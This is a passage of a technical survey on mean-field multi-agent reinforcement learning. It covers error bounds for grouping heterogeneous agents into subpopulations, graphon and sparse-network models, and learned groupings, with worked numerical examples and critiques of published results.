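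The first tests are versions of rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 agents per team. An agent's state is rock, paper or scissors, and Blue's reward is its average payoff over all pairings of a Blue and a Red agent. The teams should spread evenly over the three states, which gives a reward of zero. In the harder version, agents can only stay or move one step round the cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Blue starts entirely at rock and Red entirely at paper, so neither team can spread evenly in one step. Red's best first move is to send a third of its agents to scissors. Blue then gets −1/3 whether its agents choose rock or paper. One step later both teams can be evenly spread, so the value of the game after the start is −1/3.

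The comparison method, DDPG-MFTG, learns the planner's choice directly, as a complete rule for all states:

| Game | Method | Value in theory | Blue's average reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement | Jeloka and colleagues | 0 | 0.0 | 5 min |
| Free movement | DDPG-MFTG | 0 | 0.334 | 1.5 min |
| Restricted movement | Jeloka and colleagues | −1/3 | −0.331 | 2 h 17 min |
| Restricted movement | DDPG-MFTG | −1/3 | 3.774 | 60 h 50 min |

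The higher rewards of DDPG-MFTG are a sign of failure, because both teams trained with the same method and Red played badly. An average reward close to the theoretical value could also arise if both teams played badly, but the teams' distributions confirm the result. With the new method, the teams were evenly spread after three or four steps in the restricted game, compared with two in theory.

The other test is a battlefield on a grid, with 100 agents per team. Blue tries to reach a target that Red defends, and agents can lose their ability to act in cells where the other team is stronger. On a 4 × 4 grid, Jeloka and colleagues report that their attackers received up to ten times the reward of those trained with DDPG-MFTG. Defenders trained with the two methods received similar rewards, although the DDPG-MFTG defenders often stood still. The methods were not compared on an 8 × 8 grid with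 two targets because DDPG-MFTG needed too much computation. On this larger grid, Blue groups that started in different places headed for different targets even though they shared one rule, because the rule depends on an agent's position.

In the model, a team's strength in a cell depends on the fraction of its agents there, not the number. These experiments don't show the effect of this because the teams were always the same size. If Red had ten agents and Blue had a hundred, one Red agent would outweigh nine Blue agents. To model a battle between teams of unequal size realistically, the distributions would need to be weighted by the number of agents in each team.

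## Agents that are only roughly alike: choosing how finely to divide them

The guarantees for K subpopulations have so far assumed that any two members of a subpopulation are exactly exchangeable, but real agents rarely are. For example, two air conditioners of the same model cool rooms with different insulation, and two car drivers value ten minutes of their time differently. Treating such agents as identical adds an error that does not vanish as the number of agents grows.

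Agents can fail to be alike in two ways. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) distinguishes homogeneity, meaning that all agents have the same dynamics and costs, from anonymity, meaning that each agent responds to the others only through their empirical distribution. For example, uneven insulation breaks homogeneity, and a machine that blows its waste heat into one neighbour's room breaks anonymity.

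### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Suppose each agent i has a parameter θ_i between 0 and 1, such as the insulation of its room, and changing θ_i changes the agent's reward by at most the same amount. If a planner divides the range into K equal intervals and treats every agent in an interval as if its parameter were at the midpoint, each parameter is off by at most 1/(2K). The grouping error is therefore of order 1/K, regardless of the number of agents.

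Narrower intervals contain fewer agents. If the N agents are spread evenly, each of the K subpopulations has N/K members, and its averages fluctuate by about √(K/N). The cooperative bound (1/N) Σ √n_k also equals √(K/N) in this case.

As an illustration, set all constants to 1, so that the total error is

1/K + √(K/N).

The two terms are equal when K³ = N. For 10,000 agents, this gives about 22 subpopulations of roughly 450 agents each, and each term contributes an error of about 0.046.

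| Subpopulations | Agents in each | Grouping error | Sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.222 |
| 22 | 455 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| 34 | 294 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.316 | 0.317 |

The sum of the terms is smallest at K = (4N)^(1/3), or about 34, which is not quite the value that balances them, but any K between 20 and 60 keeps the total below 0.095. Eight times as many agents would allow twice as many subpopulations and halve the error, so the error falls as N^(−1/3), more slowly than the 1/√N for identical agents.

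The best K depends heavily on the setting. If agents respond to fractions within each subpopulation, the sampling error is K^1.5/√N, and the two sources of error are equal at K = N^(1/5). For 10,000 agents, that is about six subpopulations, with an error of 0.16 from each source. More parameters per agent raise the best K. With five parameters, K cells have a width of about K^(−1/5), and the two errors for 10,000 agents are equal, at 0.27 each, with about 720 subpopulations of 14 agents.

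### Different agents can still average out

Part of the sampling error in the bounds arises because they add the sizes of the individual errors, even when those errors mostly cancel. Suppose each of 10,000 machines has its own probability of running and forms its own subpopulation. The term √(K/N) is then 1. But if the machines run independently, the share running has a mean equal to the average of the 10,000 probabilities and a standard deviation of at most 0.005.

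Allmeier and Gast (2021), in *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems*, prove that a model does not need to divide agents into subpopulations. Their N agents change state alone or through interactions in small groups, and any given pair interacts at a rate of order 1/N. The model has one set of differential equations per agent, which predicts the probability that the agent is in each state. At any fixed time the error in these probabilities is of order 1/N, however much the agents differ, and a correction term reduces it to order 1/N².

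Allmeier and Gast imagine C identical copies of every agent. The older theory applies to this enlarged system as C grows, and they show that the resulting formulas remain accurate at C = 1. They tested the method on a computer cache whose items differ in popularity and on a queueing system with servers of different speeds. Replacing the server speeds with their average made the predictions much worse.

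Agents can be averaged even when they differ. We group them to keep the model small. Allmeier and Gast's method uses a number of equations proportional to N, or to N² with the correction, and their agents follow fixed rules. Agents that learn also need policies and value functions, and a separate set for each of 10,000 agents would take a lot of computation.

### A bound for any division of any game

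Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, bound the error introduced by grouping self-interested agents. In the original game, every player has its own rewards and transition probabilities, which may depend on the state and action of each other player. The players can be divided into K subpopulations in any way. Homogenisation then takes two steps. The first gives all members of a subpopulation the same rewards and transitions, which depend only on a player's own state and action and on the K empirical distributions of states and actions. The second makes the subpopulations infinitely large. Each real player then follows its subpopulation's policy from the resulting mean-field game.

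A player's exploitability is the most that it can gain by deviating alone. Cont and Hu prove that the average exploitability in the original game is at most its value in the mean-field game, which is zero at an equilibrium, plus two errors. The sampling error is

C₁ Σ_k (w_k + n_k/N) d(n_k),

where w_k measures how strongly rewards and transitions respond to subpopulation k, and d(n) bounds the expected Wasserstein distance between n independent draws and their average distribution. With finitely many states and actions, d(n) is √(|S||A|/n). If players respond only to the distribution of the whole population, w_k is proportional to n_k/N, and the sampling error is again of order √(K/N).

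The grouping error is C₂ times a sum over time steps of two gaps between the real players and their simplified versions. The reward gap is a root mean square over the players, while the transition gap is that of the worst player. If one player in 10,000 has a reward that is off by 0.5, the bound rises by only 0.005C₂ per step, but if its transition probabilities are off by a total of 0.5, the bound rises by 0.5C₂. Giving that player its own subpopulation would remove the transition error. When players respond only to the whole population's distribution, this adds a sampling error of order 1/N.

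A bound on average exploitability is also weaker than an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, which limits every player's gain from deviating to epsilon. If average exploitability among 10,000 players is 0.01, 100 of them could still each gain 1 by deviating.

The proof pairs each player with an imaginary twin that starts in the same state but faces the deterministic path of the mean-field game. The twins are independent, and their average distribution follows that path exactly. The bound on the gap between players and twins can grow by a factor of (1 + L_π)(L_P + W_P) per step. Here L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policies with respect to the player's state, L_P is that of the transitions with respect to the player's state and action, and W_P is that of the transitions with respect to the distributions. L_P is at least 1 if players can stay where they are. With L_π = 1, the factor is then at least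 2, so the bound can grow more than a millionfold over 20 steps. A long horizon can therefore make the guarantee useless, as in the results for exact subpopulations.

### One kind of firm or two?

Cont and Hu's example is a market in which firms decide how much to produce and how much raw material to order. The price depends on average production, and each firm has five cost coefficients. In the simplest case there are two kinds of firm: a share p of the firms pays a price c for the material, and the rest pay c′.

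A model with one subpopulation uses the average cost. Its grouping error is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) |c − c′| and does not shrink as firms enter the market. Two subpopulations have no grouping error, but their sampling error is larger by a factor of √p + √(1 − p), which is at most 1.41. Cont and Hu show that two subpopulations have the lower bound whenever

N > B / [p(1 − p)(c − c′)²],

where B collects the constants. They conclude that a lopsided mix of firms makes the simpler model adequate for larger markets.

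This conclusion comes from a shortcut. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the derivation replaces the factor √p + √(1 − p) by 2. Comparing the two bounds directly gives

N > B (√p + √(1 − p) − 1)² / [p(1 − p)(c − c′)²].

If B/(c − c′)² is 1,000, the first formula puts the threshold at 4,000 firms for an even mix and at about 101,000 when one firm in a hundred is of the first kind. The second puts it at about 690 and 910. The mix hardly matters, because a small minority adds little grouping error but also costs little to separate. (A lower bound does not guarantee a lower actual error, so neither formula settles which model is more accurate.)

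### Methods for choosing the division

Suppose that the players share the same transition probabilities, respond to the whole population's distribution, and differ only in known reward parameters. The grouping error is then proportional to the root-mean-square distance between each player's parameters and its subpopulation's average. Minimising this distance for a fixed number of subpopulations, K, is the K-means clustering problem. If the population is also large, the sampling error is negligible, so K-means nearly minimises the whole bound.

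For parameters spread evenly over [0,1], K-means divides the range into K equal intervals, and the root-mean-square distance is 1/(√12 K), or about 0.29/K. Using this in place of 1/K in the illustration lowers the balance point from 22 subpopulations to about nine. The choice of K therefore depends on the constants as much as on the rates, and the constants in Cont and Hu's theorem are loose upper bounds.

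In smaller populations, K-means may create subpopulations that are too small. Cont and Hu therefore also express the choice as a mixed-integer second-order cone program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables and a particular kind of convex constraint. The program selects K and assigns players to subpopulations so as to minimise the sum of both errors. For 10,000 players and at most 50 subpopulations, it needs about a million variables to record the assignments and the subpopulation sizes, so the exact method suits much smaller games. Cont and Hu stress that this method finds the division with the lowest bound, which may not have the lowest exploitability.

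The best number of subpopulations is smaller when states and actions are continuous. If they have d ≥ 3 dimensions in total and players have one parameter, the sampling error is of order (K/N)^(1/d), and the two sources of error balance at K = N^(1/(d+1)). With d = 3 and 10,000 players, this gives ten subpopulations and an error of 0.1 from each source, again with all constants set to 1.

A planner could avoid grouping by making the parameter part of each player's state. Cont and Hu point out that this raises the dimension from d to d + 1 and so slows the convergence of the sampling error. But the best division also converges at this slower rate, N^(−1/(d+1)), once its grouping error is included. Dividing the players therefore gives each policy a smaller state space but does not improve the rate.

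### Nearly symmetric games as a single population

*Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yardim and He, 2025) keeps all agents in one population and examines how much asymmetry this approach can handle. Its α,β-symmetric games are finite games that stay approximately unchanged when players swap places. α and β limit how far transitions and rewards may depart from exact symmetry, and both are zero when the symmetry is exact.

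Yardim and He build a mean-field game from such a finite game by first symmetrising it, so that rewards and transitions depend on the other players only through their empirical distribution. However, the finite game defines rewards and transitions only at distributions that its players can form. With three players and two actions, for example, the share of a player's opponents choosing the first action can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Yardim and He define rewards and transitions at the remaining distributions using Kirszbraun's theorem, which extends a Lipschitz function from any subset of a Euclidean space to the whole space without increasing its Lipschitz constant.

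This extension adds no sensitivity, unlike the arbitrary extensions in the derivation of mean-field Q-learning, but it cannot remove the sensitivity that the finite game already has. A mean-field approximation therefore remains poor for the radios that share a channel.

Yardim and He prove explicit bounds showing that an equilibrium of the constructed mean-field game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. Suppose, in a game with a single decision, that no player's true reward differs from the symmetrised one by more than 0.05. Replacing one reward with the other then changes the value of following a policy and the value of deviating from it by at most 0.05 each, so a player that cannot gain by deviating in the symmetrised game can gain at most 0.1 in the real one. Over H steps, the error from reward gaps grows in proportion to H. Gaps in a player's own transitions can produce an error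 on the order of H² times their size, because a wrong state affects all later rewards. Gaps in the other players' transitions also shift the population distribution. The finite number of players adds sampling error, which shrinks as N grows, but the error from asymmetry does not, so a single population is suitable only when that error is already small.

The learner evaluates policies by temporal-difference learning on trajectories of the N-player game, so it needs no model of the mean-field game. For monotone extendable games, Yardim and He prove that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples, up to logarithmic factors. A finite game is monotone extendable if it has an extension that satisfies the monotonicity condition, roughly that crowding makes a choice less attractive.

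Halving ε requires 64 times as many samples. The method of Huang, He and Krause for unknown transitions needs only four times as many, but it takes exponential time. Yardim and He also tested their learner on benchmarks with thousands of agents and report that the results support the theory.

### Steady states: why stability is no longer enough

A separate line of work concerns how much a large system differs from its mean-field prediction after running for a long time under fixed rules. For identical agents, *On the Rate of Convergence of Mean-Field Models* (2015) shows that stability is the key condition. If the deterministic limit returns to its equilibrium exponentially fast, the mean squared distance between the empirical distribution and that equilibrium is of order 1/N, like the variance of an average of N independent variables.

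*Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026) proves the same rate for agents that all differ, with parameters drawn independently from some distribution. Allmeier and Gast's result does not imply this, because it concerns fixed times and because accurate probabilities for individual agents do not guarantee an accurate empirical distribution. For example, if all agents copied one fair coin toss, each would show heads with probability one half, but the share of heads would always be 0 or 1.

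The new theorem requires more than stability. With identical agents, the limit describes only the fraction of agents in each state, and changing one agent's state changes a fraction by 1/N, whichever agent it is. When agents differ, the same fractions can lead to different futures depending on which agents are in which state, so the limit must describe every agent separately and its number of variables grows with N. Stability ensures that the fractions return to equilibrium, but it does not limit how long a change in one particular agent can keep affecting them.

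A simple example separates the two properties. Take N machines that do not interact, and let machine m forget its starting state at rate m/N, so that its deviation from its long-run behaviour shrinks like e^(−(m/N)t). Ying's stability condition requires the squared deviation of the fractions, added up over all future time, to stay below a constant that does not depend on N. Here the total for the share of running machines never exceeds 1.39, even if every machine starts as far from equilibrium as possible. But the slowest machine remembers a change for about N units of time. The squared effect of that change on the running share adds up to

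(1/N²) × (N/2) = 1/(2N),

whereas Ying's robustness condition requires it to be of order 1/N² for every agent. (The final error in this example is still of order 1/N, because the machines are independent. The condition is sufficient, not necessary.)

The proof uses robustness through the function D(w), the squared distance from equilibrium added up over all future time when the deterministic system starts at w. Along the deterministic path, D falls at a rate equal to the current squared distance. In the steady state of the random system, the expected rate of change of D is zero. The first-order effects of the random jumps add up to the deterministic movement, so their second-order effects must raise D as fast, on average, as that movement lowers it. Robustness makes the second-order effect of each jump of order 1/N². Jumps happen at a total rate of order N, so the mean squared distance is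 of order 1/N.

### An epidemic with uneven susceptibility

Ying applies the theorem to an epidemic. Agents recover after one unit of time on average, and each infected agent contacts a random other agent at rate 1. A susceptible agent with parameter θ catches the infection from such a contact with probability θ, and the parameters are uniform on [0,1]. There is also some infection from outside. At an outside rate of 0.1, the infected share x settles where

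x = ∫₀¹ (0.1 + θx)/(1.1 + θx) dθ,

which gives 14.66%.

Grouping adds surprisingly little error to this prediction. A single subpopulation with θ = 1/2 gives 14.83%, and two subpopulations with θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4 give 14.70%. The error falls by a factor of four when K doubles, faster than the 1/K rate in the illustration, because errors for agents above and below the centre of a subpopulation nearly cancel. With 10,000 agents, chance alone moves the infected share by roughly 0.4 percentage points, so a single subpopulation is accurate enough.

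Treating all agents as a single subpopulation gives inaccurate predictions for individuals. The most susceptible agents are infected 19.8% of the time and the least susceptible 9.1%, but the approximation predicts 14.8% for both. A health authority could use it to forecast how many hospital beds will be needed, but not to decide whom to vaccinate first.

The constants also matter in this example. One constant in the robustness condition rises from 205 to about 20,000 when the outside infection rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, because disturbances may then take longer to fade.

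### What each result requires

| Result | Information about the agents | Error that it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cont and Hu | rewards and transitions, or parameters that determine them | average gain from deviating |
| Yardim and He | near-symmetry of the game, then trajectories for learning | largest gain from deviating |
| Allmeier and Gast | every agent's transition rates | each agent's state probabilities |
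| Ying, with individual parameters | every agent's parameter | steady-state empirical distribution |
| Ying, with the distribution only | the distribution of parameters | steady-state empirical distribution |

Ying's last version requires the least information about individuals, but it also assumes that a small change in the distribution of parameters causes only a small change in the equilibrium. Otherwise, an unrepresentative sample of agents could settle far from the predicted equilibrium. Yardim and He's learning algorithm can run without the values of α and β, but calculating the guarantee for a particular game requires bounds on both.

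Cont and Hu take the parameters as given, from observation or from earlier estimates. When the parameters are estimated, the error in the estimates limits how finely the agents can usefully be divided. If the parameter is the probability that a machine jams, m observations of that machine leave a standard error of up to 0.5/√m. With 22 subpopulations, each interval is about 0.045 wide, and it can take around 120 observations of every machine to reduce the standard error to that width. With fewer observations, many of the assignments would be due to chance.

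## Agents on a network: subpopulations as blocks of a graphon

As the ring of infected agents showed, agents with identical dynamics and rewards need not be exchangeable if they have different neighbours. If no two agents have the same set of neighbours, each agent may be its own subpopulation. Agents can still be grouped when those in similar positions have similar connections, and a graphon describes this structure.

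### The neighbourhood mean field

Give every agent a label between 0 and 1, such as its position along a road. A graphon is a symmetric function W(α, β), with values between 0 and 1, that gives the strength of the interaction between agents labelled α and β. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use graphons for teams. Agent i of N has the label i/N and responds to the weighted shares

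z_i(x) = (1/N) Σ_j W(i/N, j/N) 1[s_j = x],

where 1[s_j = x] is 1 if agent j is in state x and 0 otherwise. In the mean-field limit, the sum becomes the neighbourhood mean field

z^α = ∫ W(α, β) μ^β dβ,

where μ^β is the state distribution at label β. The reward and next state of an agent labelled α depend on its own state and action and on z^α. If W is 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary mean field. W can also be a probability, so that two agents are linked with probability W(α, β) and each responds only to those it is linked to. Both versions have the same limit.

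### Two towns

Suppose that W is constant on K × K blocks, with the value B_kl between blocks k and l. If block l contains a share w_l of the agents and has the average distribution μ^l, the integral becomes

z^k = Σ_l w_l B_kl μ^l.

All agents in a block respond to the same mixture of K distributions. Swapping two agents in the same block leaves every weight unchanged, so they are exchangeable if their dynamics and rewards are the same. A block graphon therefore recovers K subpopulations, and the matrix B determines how strongly each responds to the others.

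As an example, take two towns of equal size, with weights of 0.8 within a town and 0.2 between them. In the first town 30% of people are infected, and in the second 10%. The weighted shares are

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.13 and 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.07.

The weights in each average add up to 0.5. Dividing by this total gives normalised shares of 26% and 14%, compared with 20% in the whole population.

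If infected people recover with probability 0.3 per step and healthy people fall ill with probability 0.8 times the normalised share, 35.6% of the first town and 17.1% of the second are infected one step later. If everybody responded to the overall share of 20%, the figures would be 32.2% and 21.4%. With normalisation, infections eventually settle at 62.5% in both towns. Using the raw shares of 0.13 and 0.07 instead halves the probability of falling ill and lowers the long-run level to 25%.

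Block sizes matter as much as the weights. If the first town has 900 people and the second 100, someone in the small town gives the large one a total weight of 0.18 and their own town 0.08. About 69% of the influence on them comes from the large town, although each tie to it is a quarter as strong as a tie within their own town.

A planner still needs all K distributions, even though each agent responds to only one mixture of them, because the current mixture doesn't determine its next value. For example, the first town's normalised share is 26% when infections are at 30% and 10% in the two towns, and also when they are at 26% in both. One step later, it is 31.9% in the first case and 33.6% in the second.

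### When the overall average is enough

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, argue that a team can sometimes ignore the network altogether. Their agents respond to averages with weights W(i, j), where both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix sum to 1. Each agent's reward is a linear function of the averages it sees, plus a term for its own state and action. Since the columns sum to 1, every agent has the same total influence, and

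(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j W(i, j) 1[s_j = x] = (1/N) Σ_j 1[s_j = x].

The team's average reward therefore depends on the network only through the agents' own states and actions. By the paper's main theorem, a policy's value differs from its value in an ordinary mean-field limit, without a network, by an amount of order 1/√N.

The theorem is wrong as stated, because it allows transitions to depend on the neighbours in any Lipschitz way. The two towns of equal size with normalised weights meet its conditions when the discount factor is below 0.38. After one step, 26.3% of their population is infected, but the model without a network predicts 26.8%. This gap does not shrink as the towns grow.

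The gap is larger if the towns are cut off from each other. Suppose everyone in one town is in state 1 and everyone in the other is in state 0. An agent in state 1 stays there with probability equal to the share of 1s it sees, and agents in state 0 never leave it. Nothing changes in the real system, so half the agents remain in state 1. The model predicts a quarter after one step and almost none after a few more.

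The result does hold if neighbours affect only the rewards, not the transitions or policies. In simulations by Mondal and colleagues, each firm interacted with five others, and the error fell as the number of firms grew, even when the rewards were slightly nonlinear.

### Approximating a graphon by blocks

Few real networks consist of exact blocks. Hu and colleagues therefore choose M evenly spaced labels and treat each agent as if it had the nearest one, which is at most 1/(2M) from its own. If L_W is the Lipschitz constant of W with respect to each label, every weight is off by at most L_W/M. For W(α, β) = 1 − |α − β| and ten blocks, this bound is 0.1.

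Errors in the weights change the neighbourhood mean fields, which in turn change the next states. The discrepancy can grow by a factor of up to 1 + L_P per step, where L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions. The resulting error in the value of a policy is of order 1/M if γ(1 + L_P) is below 1, which is another weak-coupling condition, and if the policies change gradually with the label.

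W may jump, provided it is Lipschitz between the jumps, but agents with similar labels must have similar neighbourhoods. For example, suppose W is 1 for labels less than r apart and 0 otherwise. Two agents whose labels differ by d then respond to ranges of labels that differ only in two pieces of length d, so the error is still of order 1/M.

A finite team of N agents adds an error of order 1/√N, if its network approaches the graphon at that rate. Adding blocks makes learning harder, since the planner has to choose a rule for each one, but each agent's average gets no noisier because it still covers the whole neighbourhood. Hu and colleagues compared their method with three others on teams of 40 agents. In an epidemic game it beat independent learners by a wide margin, and only QMIX, which trains the agents' Q-functions jointly, did comparably well. The advantage shrank as the number of blocks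 rose from two to ten, which they attribute to the larger space of possible rules.

### Games in which the links change at every step

A stochastic block model is a random network in which the probability of a link depends only on the blocks of the two agents. If the links are drawn once and then stay fixed, two members of a block have different neighbours and are not exactly exchangeable. *Reinforcement Learning for SBM Graphon Games with Re-Sampling* (Huo, Peralta and colleagues, 2023) redraws the links at every step. Its motivating example is the pandemic, when people's contacts varied from day to day. Because the links are redrawn, members of a block have the same chances of meeting everybody else, so the transition probabilities are symmetric within blocks.

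The agents are self-interested and know neither the link probabilities nor the dynamics. They learn from one continuous run of the finite game, and nobody controls the population's distribution. In each round, the agents keep their policies fixed while they estimate Q-functions, then shift their policies towards the better actions. Huo and colleagues prove that this leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error of at most ε plus a term of order 1/√n, where n is the size of the smallest subpopulation. Learning takes on the order of ε⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

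In the limit, subpopulation k responds to (1/K) Σ_l B_kl μ^l. This is the earlier formula for blocks of equal width, so a subpopulation's size does not affect its influence. The theorem also requires every policy to draw the distributions towards a single steady state. The sufficient condition is

p_s/2 + p_a + p_μ < 1,

where the three constants bound how much an agent's next-state distribution changes with its state, its action and its neighbourhood. It is a strong requirement. In the two-town epidemic, the first and last terms alone add up to 1.5.

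### Sampling neighbours according to their weights

Computing a neighbourhood mean field exactly may require observing thousands of agents. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a sample, extending earlier work that sampled agents uniformly. With n agents and w_ij = W(i/n, j/n), they set each agent's weight on itself to zero and normalise the rest:

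w̄_ij = w_ij / Σ_m w_im.

At every step, agent i draws κ agents independently and with replacement, choosing agent j with probability w̄_ij. It then counts their states equally, because the weights already set the sampling probabilities. The expected result is the exact normalised neighbourhood mean field.

In the two equal towns, about 80% of the draws for a resident of the first town come from that town, and the estimated infection share averages 26%, compared with 20% under uniform sampling. With κ = 25, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, regardless of the size of the towns.

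All agents share one Q-function, Q(s, a, z), where s and a are an agent's own state and action, and z records how many of the κ sampled neighbours are in each state-action pair. A table for it has

|S||A| × C(κ + |S||A| − 1, |S||A| − 1)

entries. With three states, three actions and κ = 8, this is 115,830, whatever the number of agents. Listing the eight neighbours' states and actions in order instead of counting them would take 387 million entries, and the full joint table for 25 agents has about 7 × 10²³.

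The learner fills in the table by value iteration, estimating each entry's future value from m simulated next steps of a smaller system with κ + 1 agents. After training, each agent draws a new sample at every step, looks up the best action for that sample and takes it without further coordination.

Anand and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the value of the learned policy is below the optimum by at most

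1/(4√κ (1 − γ)) + (2L_P R/(1 − γ)²) √[(|S| ln 2 + |A| ln(20R|A|κ/(1 − γ)²))/(2κ)].

Here R bounds the reward, and L_P, assumed to be at least 1, is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions. Up to a logarithmic factor, the bound is of order 1/√κ and does not depend on n. As with uniform sampling, the bound is large for realistic sample sizes. With R = L_P = 1, γ = 0.9, two states and two actions, κ must be about 900,000 before the bound falls below 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible value.

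### What the sampling guarantee leaves out

The "optimum" in this theorem assumes that neighbours act in the agent's favour, because the learner evaluates a next state by maximising over the neighbours' actions as well as the agent's own. Anand and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on achievable returns. In operation, agents control only their own actions, so their returns can fall well below this bound.

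Suppose robots choose between two aisles at every step. A robot earns 0.1 for being in aisle 1 and loses an amount equal to the share of its neighbours in the same aisle. The learner assumes that all of a robot's neighbours will pick whichever aisle the robot does not, so aisle 1 seems better by 0.1. Every robot goes there and earns −0.9 per step, whereas choosing by a fair coin toss would earn about −0.45. A larger κ does not help.

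The current makeup of an agent's neighbourhood also does not determine its makeup one step later. In the two towns, the same 26% can lead to different shares at the next step, because an agent's neighbours respond to their own neighbourhoods. The shared Q-function averages over these cases. For a block graphon, adding the block to each agent's state solves the problem, since the counts then record each block separately. But with two blocks and κ = 8, the table grows from 115,830 entries to about 19 million.

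The proof also bounds the difference between two neighbourhoods at later steps by their difference at the start. Under strong coupling the difference can grow, as in the earlier example where an imbalance doubled at every step, and the bound does not include a weak-coupling condition that would rule out such growth.

### Twenty-five robots in a warehouse

Anand and colleagues tested their method on 25 simulated robots arranged in a 5 × 5 grid on a unit square. Pairs of robots up to 0.3 apart have equal weights, and all other pairs have zero weight. Each robot is idle, in transit or working. Working gives the highest reward, but it is harder to start and gives less reward when neighbours are working too. Over 30 runs for each sample size κ, the average reward rose with κ and was close to its final level from about κ = 8.

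They treat κ = 24 as the optimum without sampling because each robot has 24 teammates. But neighbouring grid points are 0.2 or 0.25 apart, depending on whether the grid reaches the edges of the square, so no robot has more than eight others within range. Drawing 24 times with replacement gives only an estimate of the average over these neighbours, while looking at each one once would give it exactly. The experiment therefore shows that small samples can work, but not that sampling saves effort.

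In this game, one working neighbour is enough to reduce the value of a robot's state to 40%, the lowest level. Small samples do harm mainly because they can miss that neighbour. With eight neighbours, eight draws miss a particular one 34% of the time, and 24 draws miss it 4% of the time. The experiment did not test the Q-function in the theorem, because it used a smaller table that left out the neighbours' actions. At κ = 8, this table has 45 possible counts instead of 12,870.

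### Sparse networks

The graphon methods require dense networks, in which each agent's number of neighbours grows in proportion to N. If the two equal towns have 10,000 people in total and the weights are link probabilities, each person has about 5,000 links. When half the population is infected, the infected share of a person's contacts fluctuates by about 0.7 percentage points. For a road junction with four neighbours, the fluctuation is 25 points, regardless of the size of the city.

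These fluctuations change the outcome whenever agents respond nonlinearly. Suppose that each neighbour has failed independently with probability 0.1, and an agent fails with probability equal to the square of the failed share among its d neighbours. Its true probability of failing is

0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9/d.

With 5,000 neighbours this is almost exactly 0.01, the mean-field prediction. With four it is 0.0325, more than three times as high. Neighbours also do not stay independent, because they influence one another through the same few links.

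The first extensions of graphon games to moderately sparse networks used Lᵖ graphons, in *Learning Sparse Graphon Mean Field Games* (2022), and graphexes, in *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs* (2024). Both still require the average number of neighbours to grow without limit. *Graphexon Mean Field Games on Large Network Limits* (2026) and *Mean Field Games* (2026) continue the theoretical work on sparse limits.

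Fabian, Cui and Koeppl (2025), in *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, allow the average number of neighbours to stay finite as the network grows. They assume local weak convergence, which means that the probability distribution of a randomly chosen agent's surroundings approaches a fixed limit. Several standard models of random networks have this property, including many with a few very well-connected hubs.

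Fabian and colleagues group agents into subpopulations by degree, the number of neighbours an agent has. Agents in a subpopulation share a policy but need not be exchangeable, since one agent with three neighbours may be next to a hub and another at the edge of the network. For any fixed policies, Fabian and colleagues prove that the empirical distribution of states in each subpopulation converges to a deterministic limit. They do not prove a rate of convergence, so the theorem does not show how many agents are needed for the limit to be a good approximation.

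The limit is also too complicated to compute exactly, because an agent's future can depend on the whole network. Fabian and colleagues instead use an approximation that groups all agents above a chosen degree into one subpopulation. These agents respond to an average, as in an ordinary mean field. An agent with a lower degree k responds to k random neighbours, drawn independently at each step. A neighbour's chance of having degree k is proportional to k times the share of agents with that degree, because well-connected agents appear in more neighbourhoods.

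Ignoring the hubs would not work. In one typical network model, the 4% of agents with more than five neighbours account for about a third of all link ends.

Fabian and colleagues tested the approximation on eight real networks. These are some of the average total variation distances between the predicted and the simulated distributions of states:

| Network | Agents | Problem | Lᵖ graphon | Graphex | Fabian and colleagues |
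|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDA | 26,000 | epidemic | 24.0% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| YouTube | 3.2 million | epidemic | 22.9% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| YouTube | 3.2 million | colouring | 38.5% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| Yahoo | 653,000 | rumour | 9.7% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

The new method had a smaller error than the two older ones in all 32 combinations of network and problem. With 3.2 million agents, chance cannot explain an error of 3.5%. At least part of it comes from treating neighbours as independent draws. A more detailed approximation that tracks how neighbours change reduced the error to 2.9%, but it was too slow for the colouring and rumour problems.

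Fabian and colleagues also trained policies, both in the approximate model and directly on synthetic networks. On a network of 1,598 agents, direct training achieved a reward of −11.1 in the epidemic problem, compared with −22.4 for independent learners. In the rumour problem, direct training reached only 0.17, barely more than the 0.12 of independent learners. The approximate model predicted a reward of 1.33 for the policy trained in it, but they do not report that policy's reward on the network itself.

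## When the subpopulations are not given: learning the grouping

Most of the guarantees so far assume that somebody has already divided the agents correctly. But a stock trader cannot see which of the other traders avoid risk. Several algorithms therefore form groups during training by clustering agents whose behaviour or circumstances look similar. These groups may not be subpopulations, because their members may not be exchangeable.

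### Clustering recent actions

Subramanian and colleagues adapt multi-type Q-learning to agents of unknown types. Their algorithm first assigns every agent to a random group and keeps a buffer of each agent's last few actions. After each step, it regroups the agents by running K-means on this buffer. Each Q-function takes as input one mean action per group of neighbours, as it does when the subpopulations are known.

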